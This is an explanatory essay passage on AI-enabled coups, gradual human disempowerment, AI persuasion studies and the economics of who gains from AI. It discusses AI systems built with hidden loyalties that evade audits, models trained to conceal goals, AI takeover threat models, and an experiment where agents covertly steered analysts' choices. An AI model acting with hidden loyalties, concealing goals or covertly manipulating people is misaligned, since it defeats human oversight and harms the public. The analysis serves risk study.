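Refusal to cooperate can also matter after a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson described a case in Ghana where military rulers handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. Rulers with sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who would not cooperate, so strikes and resignations would be much less effective.

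A ruler who needs human helpers has to offer them an ideology or a share of the rewards, which limits what the ruler can openly do. People often cooperate with terrible rulers anyway, and the Khmer Rouge found enough helpers to kill about a quarter of all Cambodians. A ruler served by AI would not face even this limit, because there would be no one to persuade.

### Why a few soldiers can be enough

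Coups have often succeeded with very small forces. 80,000 Hours cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, the 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The rest of the army could have crushed any of these groups.

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what others do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers don't want to fire on their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they support whichever side they expect to win.

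Suppose an officer prefers the elected government. Backing it is worth 4 to the officer, and ending up on the losing side is worth −10. If the coup has a chance p of succeeding, staying loyal is worth 4 − 10p and joining the coup is worth −10(1 − p). Joining is better once p is above 70 percent, despite the officer's preference for the government. A coup can therefore succeed because enough officers wrongly believe it has already won and join it.

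This is why plotters often seize broadcasters and announce that they are in control. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that such announcements are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". Expectations can also defeat a stronger side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that the plotters in the Soviet Union in 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but called off their attack on parliament after Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters.

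Machines that always obey a coup plotter would act regardless of which side was winning. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that control of 10 percent of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A small force that obeyed the plotter could also draw the rest of an army into a coup. Suppose an army has 100 units, ten of which would never join. Another ten would join once they saw 10 units taking part, ten more once they saw 20, and so on, with the last ten joining at 90. No unit would go first, so no coup would start. If machines that obeyed the plotter replaced the ten units that would never join, the first group would follow them, then the next, until all 100 units were taking part. But if the first group waited for 15 units instead of 10, only the ten machine units would take part.

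Singh's account has limits that also apply to AI. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach adds that beliefs about who deserved to rule were decisive in some earlier coup attempts. In 1944, German officers thought their soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, and in 1936 a Japanese revolt collapsed after the emperor condemned it. Another limit is that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

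Coups are rare in mature democracies. According to Forethought, soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated army would have whatever loyalties its designers gave it.

### AI that obeys an institution's leader

A head of state could use openly loyal AI to stage a coup if the AI could do the work of soldiers or officials, the state deployed it widely, and it put the leader's orders above the law. Senior commanders could exploit such systems too. A company's chief executive could similarly replace employees with AI that answered only to the chief executive.

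A president could do all of this openly. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves people to judge whether those instructions are legal, so a president could present obedience to the commander-in-chief as normal. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but he was not confident that its text would forbid an army of robots that obeyed the president.

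Even if the machines were programmed to follow the law, it would be hard to decide what they should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Commanders might not trust a machine to decide. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but that phrase does not specify who decides what is lawful.

A plan this visible could fail if legislators, judges, officers or journalists objected in time, or if the state kept control of its weapons divided among many officers. Forethought expects scrutiny to be weakest during a war or other emergency, when a government might rush new systems into service.

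### AI with hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. It could enable a coup only if someone managed to create it, tests failed to detect it, and it gained influence over the government or armed forces. Forethought thinks the executives of a leading AI developer are the most likely to attempt this, though government officials, senior employees or foreign agents could too.

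Weapons manufacturers have not staged coups with their own products. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons and the armed forces buy from several companies. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and the second would largely disappear if one developer's AI designed most of the weapons.

Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their goals, but these models are crude and easy to detect. Detection methods should improve, though auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty if their AI were much weaker than the developer's or if they had too little access to the developer's systems.

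A company that secretly trained an AI model to be loyal to it would face a harder technical task than a president who openly demanded obedience. Employees might notice, and someone could discover the loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model. The armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and Davidson thinks one company might find it too difficult to control them all secretly.

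The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that an executive whose AI could hide a loyalty should worry that it was also hiding goals of its own. Even a 5 percent chance of that might deter someone who already had a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that its AI was safe and might be willing to deploy it widely anyway. He agreed that a company seriously worried about losing control would hesitate to put its AI into the military, which would make a coup less likely.

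### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group might also have far better AI than everyone else. It could use that AI to plan a campaign for power, influence the public, break into military systems or develop weapons. If its opponents had equally good AI, they could use it to resist. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous only if the AI provides a large advantage and others lack it for long enough for the group to use that advantage.

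AI company executives are the most likely to have exclusive access to the best AI models, because new models reach their companies first. A government could gain it by taking over AI development. Many employees now need the best models for their research. If AI did that research, a few executives might be the only people still using them.

Safety is often a good reason to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. This gave defenders time to prepare, but it also let one company decide which of them could start first.

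It is uncertain how much superior AI would help in a struggle for power. Davidson told AXRP that recent studies had made him think AI could become very good at persuasion. He expected skill at political strategy to come later than skill at coding and mathematics, because developers can check a program quickly but may have to wait years to see whether a political plan worked. He was also unsure whether exclusive access to superior AI would be enough for a president to stage a coup. He thought a president would more likely use it for advice on getting loyal AI into the government and armed forces.

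These risk factors reinforce one another, so they are not independent. If each had a 10 percent chance of arising independently, all three would arise together 0.1 percent of the time. If exclusive access raised the chance of each of the other two to 50 percent, the figure would be 2.5 percent. A coup might not need all three.

### How this compares with AI seizing power for itself

Davidson and his co-authors see a close parallel between an AI-enabled coup and a takeover by AI. In both, AI that surpasses human experts overcomes everyone who tries to resist it. The difference is whether the AI acts for a small group or for itself.

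Solving alignment would make an AI takeover much less likely, but it would not prevent a coup, because a well-aligned system could faithfully serve a dictator. A coup could also happen without alignment being solved, since a leader might wrongly believe that an AI was loyal, seize power with its help, and then lose power to it. Preparing a coup could make it easier for the AI to take over, because the plotters would have to rely heavily on it and could not ask most people to help supervise it.

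A coup by people also requires a more familiar motive than a takeover by AI. An AI seizing power for itself would have to develop goals its makers did not intend, whereas many people already want more power, and some of them run governments or AI companies. Davidson expects people to be able to create hidden loyalties in AI systems before an AI can conceal its own goals equally well. A team could spend months on the deception, but an AI acting alone would have to figure out its situation and the tests it faced by itself.

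Davidson told AXRP that he would rank AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover and ahead of terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. He thinks additional work on coups may be more valuable than on AI takeover because so few people study coups.

How to weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of an AI takeover depends on how bad each would be. Suppose a policy cut the chance of a coup by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of an AI takeover by 1 point. The policy would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad. If a coup were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the policy would do twice as much harm as good.

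### How likely a coup might be

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but thinks countermeasures could make it very low. When Filan asked for a number, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover and did not specify a date for either.

Davidson considered it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain at least some influence. He was less sure that anyone would attempt something as extreme as a coup, or that the technology would work as the plotters hoped, and he suggested a chance of about 40 percent for each. Multiplying these gives 16 percent, which he treated as roughly in the same range as 10 percent. The result would be 4 percent if each step had a 20 percent chance, and 36 percent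 if each had a 60 percent chance.

When explaining the estimate, Davidson wondered whether it should be higher, since either a president or a company could attempt a coup. He thinks the danger is greater in autocracies such as China and Russia, where leaders already face fewer checks. These are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of similar events to test them against.

### Whether power would stay divided anyway

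AI may never provide a large enough advantage for a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's abilities could stop improving or rivals could catch up. Voters, courts, companies and the press would also have strong reasons to resist anyone who tried to take power from them. In late 2026, several developers still have comparable resources, which makes it harder for one group to get exclusive access to the most advanced AI.

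Davidson and his co-authors agree that a single dominant developer would make a coup much more likely. But competition between developers would not stop a president from demanding loyal AI from several of them. People can resist a power grab only if they notice it in time, and the public knows little about how developers use their unreleased models.

Another objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly and would be especially careful with weapons that could act alone. They may be reliably cautious, because a weapon that a domestic plotter could hijack might also be vulnerable to a foreign enemy. Forethought replies that the fear of falling behind another country could overcome this caution, and that a plotter would not need to control the whole army. 80,000 Hours reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field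 a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. But fielding one such weapon would fall far short of replacing enough soldiers to make a coup possible.

### When fear of a power grab leads to one

Warnings about coups could encourage them. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble for power, in which each side tries to seize control because it expects the others to. It also worries that publicising the danger of a coup could give people the idea of attempting one.

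Forethought argues that even powerful people should want limits that apply to everyone, because they do not know who would win a struggle for power. If five groups were equally likely to win, each would have an 80 percent chance of living under someone else's control. The argument is strongest before anyone has a clear lead, because a group that thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning would find it much less persuasive.

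Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could be safer than today's situation, in which few rules constrain AI companies or the officials who might make demands of them. He thinks several regulated projects would probably be safer still. With as few as two independent developers, each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI shut down a robot controlled by the other's.

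### Whether rule by a few would have to be bad

A small group with complete control might still use AI to make everyone rich. 80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that rulers whom nobody could threaten would have less reason to censor or torture people. Someone might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless AI race, and then govern well.

80,000 Hours finds these arguments unconvincing. People willing to seize power may have other dangerous traits, and good intentions can fade when nobody can object. A ruler who did not need to fear the public could ignore it. Even a kind ruler could make a serious moral mistake that no one else had the power to correct.

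The strongest reason for concern is that the outcome could be permanent. AI systems could continue to enforce a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. If machines did all the work and fighting, a strike or an uprising would have little effect. People who trusted a ruler to be good therefore could not reverse that choice if they turned out to be wrong.

A coup in the country leading in AI could also affect the rest of the world. Davidson told AXRP that as long as power in the United States remained divided, its companies would compete to sell AI abroad and many Americans would oppose dominating their allies. A dictator could instead force the companies to charge other countries as much as possible.

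In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that a small elite could also gain control without a coup, through more gradual changes.

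## How most people could lose influence without any seizure of power

Hadshar warned that most people could lose influence gradually, without anyone plotting to take power. If AI supplied the work and most of the tax revenue that a government now gets from its citizens, the government could keep holding elections but have much less reason to care what voters wanted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also influence these systems without trying, because none of the systems has ever been able to run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet lost it.

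### The economy, culture and the state

About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, less of that money would reach workers, and companies would have more reason to serve other AI-run businesses or whoever owned the AI.

If GDP tripled while labour's share of it fell from 60 to 20 percent, workers as a group would earn as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share without a loss of income "relative disempowerment". In the "absolute" version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

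Culture has also depended on people. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with the community that held it. AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers, and faster than people could learn to resist the harmful ones. In a small example from 2023, users posted their conversations with "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could easily slip into the same behaviour.

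The state depends on people for taxes, for its police and army, and for making and applying laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of this work to become more efficient and keep up with rival states. Crime might fall and public services might improve. But politicians might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, until few people could understand the law without AI's help.

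These systems can keep each other in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also flow the other way, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, taxing AI companies to support people without jobs would protect those people's incomes but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

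Solving alignment would not prevent this loss of influence, because most people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI revenue with oil revenue. A government that lives on oil can stay rich without educating its citizens or helping them start businesses. Drago and Laine expect AI to similarly weaken the incentive for governments and companies to invest in people, because they would get little return from investing in people whom AI could outperform. They argue that the government would have less reason to pay for schools even if, as some people reply, parents will always want human teachers.

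Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached those levels, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries, so the share of revenue isn't a reliable warning by itself.

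AI could be worse than oil in some ways. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to run the oil fields and guard the palace, and has some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace both the workers and the guards, and it would not run out.

The oil comparison fits best when control of the best AI is concentrated. Oil makes governments rich because it often sells for far more than it costs to pump. If several companies sold equally good AI, however, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it, leaving less profit to tax. More of the gains would go to customers and to the owners of scarce things such as land, energy and chips.

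### What oil has done to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments pay for stronger security forces and keep taxes low, which weakens demands for representation.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that depend on oil may have been undemocratic for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from the 19th century, and found no tendency for oil to make countries less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. They argued that foreign companies had taken much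 of the profit until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. If they are right, the danger comes from a government having the money, so it matters how AI's profit is split between the state and the developers.

There is also direct evidence that taxation makes people demand more from their government. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a campaign to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city. Residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. The experiment measured what citizens did, but a government that no longer needed their money might ignore them however active they were.

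Existing institutions seem to make a large difference. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person.

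This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but Norwegians still work, and their government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when its government depends somewhat less on its citizens, but no country has tested what happens when a government hardly needs them.

Autocracies also differ widely in how much they share resource wealth with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich rulers share more when they face a credible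 threat of revolt. AI that could detect and suppress a revolt early would remove that threat.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Voters would also lose influence if a few companies or officials could change what voters want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

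In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

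The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by people was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

An AI also has to get people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force people into such conversations, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude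 that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

Even a small effect on how people vote could matter if one chatbot reached enough of them. Suppose half of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1 percent of those users from one side of a referendum to the other. The gap would change by 1 point, enough to decide a very close vote. If people instead used several chatbots with different biases, some of the effects would cancel out.

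There is little sign of this yet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has carried over to the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest.

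### Who decides what AI tells people

Developers' choices affect how persuasive their models are and what the models will argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

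In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in these theories. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. Such safeguards protect the public, but a company that can set them can also remove them or make its models favour its own political views.

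AI may influence people more when they ask it to help with their work. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme for farmers with the help of an AI agent. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Anthropic tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts.

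The analysts matched the agent 86 percent of the time, when they should have matched it about half the time without any influence. Those who had started with the opposite preference changed their minds in 60 percent of cases. Although 77 percent used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15 percent acknowledged it. Anthropic had deliberately given the agents strong preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. But officials who used AI to prepare their decisions could be influenced in the same way, even if no voter talked to a persuasive chatbot.

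### How separate harms could combine

Losing influence could also leave a society less able to handle other dangers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, false information has made public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

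*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that those harms will make each other much worse, and that the total will be catastrophic. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who could protect themselves would have less reason to help, and false information would make it harder to agree on what to do.

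To see why such links matter, suppose a government can cope with two emergencies a year and faces five kinds, each with a 20 percent chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 6 percent. If unrest and weaker institutions doubled the chance of each, the chance of three or more would rise to about 32 percent.

Bales starts with a world where no single actor dominates, but thinks the combined harms could produce extreme concentration of power, or a world run by AI systems that nobody effectively controls. They could also make it easier for AI to take over deliberately. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and chooses to focus on interactions that make things worse. He acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, for example if a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms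 too.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback loops that make the problem worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people who saw their influence shrinking could organise, strike or elect new governments. But he also argues that fear of advanced AI could cause a major conflict before the technology itself had done much damage, because people react to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank.

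Voters would also keep their legal power. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose all influence once the economy stopped needing their labour. Still, retired people live in countries where human officials carry out the law, and where most voters have jobs or expect to retire one day. Votes would have less effect if AI ran the administration and nobody could make it obey a new government. People therefore have the most power to protect their position while employers and armies still need them.

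Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI persuasion could let small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents. But they also warn that if everybody relied on the same few models, the companies supplying them could gain power by deciding which positions the models could be used to promote. Several independent suppliers would make that harder.

### Why breaking up companies might not be enough

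More competition would weaken any one company's control over information and reduce the profits that the oil comparison depends on. It would do much less to keep people's work valuable, and it could make that work lose value faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge of decisions to lose business to those that let AI decide, and they expect states to face the same pressure from rival states.

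Suppose companies run by AI start with a tenth of the economy and grow by 20 percent a year, while companies run by people grow by 5 percent. The two groups would be the same size after about 16 years, even though the human-run companies would have more than doubled. This could happen even if each owner made a sensible decision and no company dominated its market.

A single developer could slow this loss of influence by refusing to sell AI for certain jobs, but it would then have enormous power over every business that wanted to buy. A law that kept people in charge of important decisions would avoid that problem if all competitors had to follow it. Foreign companies and armies would be the hardest to include.

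## Who receives the gains and who bears the risks

People could keep their political influence and still receive little of the wealth that AI creates. That wealth can reach them through higher wages, lower prices, shares in the companies that profit, tax-funded public spending, and free AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech at Yale that middle-class American households rely mainly on wages, while wealthy ones get most of their income from capital, such as shares and businesses, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. A technology that raises profits more than wages would therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

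### How market power moves gains from users to owners

Suppose an AI service costs $10 per customer to run, and the amounts that a million potential customers think it is worth are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Competing companies would push the price down to about $10. About 900,000 people would buy the service, and it would be worth $40.5 million more to them in total than they paid.

A monopolist would make the most profit by charging $55. Only 450,000 people would buy, and their combined gain would fall to about $10.1 million. The monopolist would earn $20.3 million. The other $10.1 million would be lost, because people who value the service at between $10 and $55 would do without it.

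The market in 2026 is closer to the first case. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, Barr said that vigorous competition had kept access to AI fairly broad, but warned that if a few companies came to dominate, their owners and managers would become much wealthier. Free use is especially easy to lose because a company without rivals could start charging for it.

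Few people would share much in those profits. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold 2 percent, according to the survey Barr cited. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), he had put the top tenth's share at 59 percent. In both estimates, the bottom half hold less than 3 percent.

### Workers' falling share of income

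Labour's share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In the United States it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). It had stayed between 60 and 65 percent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. If workers still received 62 percent of the same output, their pay would be about 17 percent higher.

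On another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This could make 2026 the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it isn't directly comparable with the first.

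Labour's share of income began to fall two decades before ChatGPT, so AI probably explains little of the decline so far. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that profit margins have reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind them mostly to older kinds of automation, restrained hiring and investment. Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers and that part of the decline reflected measurement problems, though the downward trend was still clear.

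### What happens if machines stop needing workers

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI could push labour's share of income far lower. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. As capital became plentiful, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that work without people would remove this limit on inequality.

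Economists describe how easily capital replaces labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When capital per worker grows k-fold, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is multiplied by k^(1 − 1/σ). If capital starts with 40 percent of income, its share changes like this:

| Capital per worker | Hard to replace workers (σ = 0.5) | Easy to replace workers (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
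| Unchanged | 40% | 40% |
| Doubles | 25% | 49% |
| Grows 10-fold | 6% | 68% |
| Grows 100-fold | 0.7% | 87% |

Pay can still rise as labour's share falls. In the standard model behind the formula, output per worker rises about 21-fold and wages rise 4.6-fold in the last case on the right, even though labour's share falls from 60 to 13 percent. Wages would be much less secure if machines could do everything. If a robot could do a job for $2 an hour, a person competing with it could not charge much more.

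Income would then depend mostly on what people already owned. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poorer Americans' wealth is often in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots. Fast-growing AI companies can also stay private for years, which keeps most small investors out.

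### Whether labour's share could fall to zero

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every standard model of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share would reach 100 percent only if machines replaced people perfectly in every job or capital grew without limit.

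Fast progress makes unlimited growth harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines have to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. Investors stop adding to the stock of machines once another one would earn less than that. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent. That would still leave workers with roughly half of today's share or less, so his argument is much stronger against the predicted end point than against the prediction that capital's share will rise.

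People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it. If a fifth of all spending went to live performers, carers and others whom customers did not want a machine to replace, labour's share of income could not fall below 20 percent. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep finding new kinds of valuable work, as they did when machines took over farming. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive if AI did everything. That is a reason to doubt the forecast of endless inherited fortunes, but new property laws could be worse for people who own little.

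### When a good bet for a developer is a bad one for society

The people who gain most from AI may not be the ones who lose most if it goes wrong. Suppose a developer gains 1 by moving fast and loses 2 in a catastrophe that destroys its business. If the chance of catastrophe is p, moving fast pays as long as (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 2, which means p can be as high as one-third. The general rule is:

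highest acceptable risk = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If society as a whole gains 5 from the same decision and loses 100 in a catastrophe, it should accept a risk of no more than 4.8 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the developer has an expected gain of 0.4, while society has an expected loss of 16. Society's loss includes the harm to rival developers, but most of it falls on people outside the industry.

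Several policies might bring the two limits closer together:

| Change | Gain | Loss | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no change | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Developer, after a 90% tax on all profits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Developer, if a tax takes 90% of the gain from speed only | 0.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Developer, if it had to bear ten times the loss | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Society, no change | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
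| Society, if fairer sharing doubled the value of the gains | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

An ordinary profits tax doesn't change how much risk the developer will accept, because it reduces the future profits at risk and the gain from speed by the same proportion. Making the developer bear a larger loss would lower that limit in principle, but a company can't pay more than it owns.

Spreading ownership of the company does not change the limit either if its managers still aim only to maximise profit. Even if every citizen owned an equal share, the company would still accept a risk of one-third. The limit would fall to 4.8 percent only if the owners could make the managers count everything the owners stood to lose, including their lives. But people with tiny shares have little reason to study the danger or attend a shareholders' meeting.

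Sharing the gains from AI more fairly makes a somewhat larger risk reasonable for society, since an extra $1,000 means more to a poor family than to a billionaire. How much risk is reasonable also varies from person to person. Someone with a fatal illness might sensibly accept more danger for an earlier cure than a healthy 20-year-old would.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

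The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" at 18 percent on average if governments and companies took no further precautions, with a statistical range of 12 to 25 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 11 percent. They rated the risk's severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average, just behind the three highest-rated risks, at 3.49 each. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

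The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to centralised power. Across most of the 24 risks, they rated the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, developers as moderately or highly vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention. Saeri and colleagues describe the gap between responsibility and vulnerability as moral hazard, in which those who make a risky decision leave others to bear much of the harm.

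The 18 percent figure covers more outcomes than lasting rule by a few. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, the collapse of democracy around the world or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than 0.1 percent of a year's world output. The category also combined concentrated power with unfairly shared benefits, so two experts could give the same number while imagining quite different futures.

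The panelists were AI risk specialists, 79 percent of them from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with accurate records do. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks specialists worry about most than of how likely each one is.

### Countries without a frontier developer

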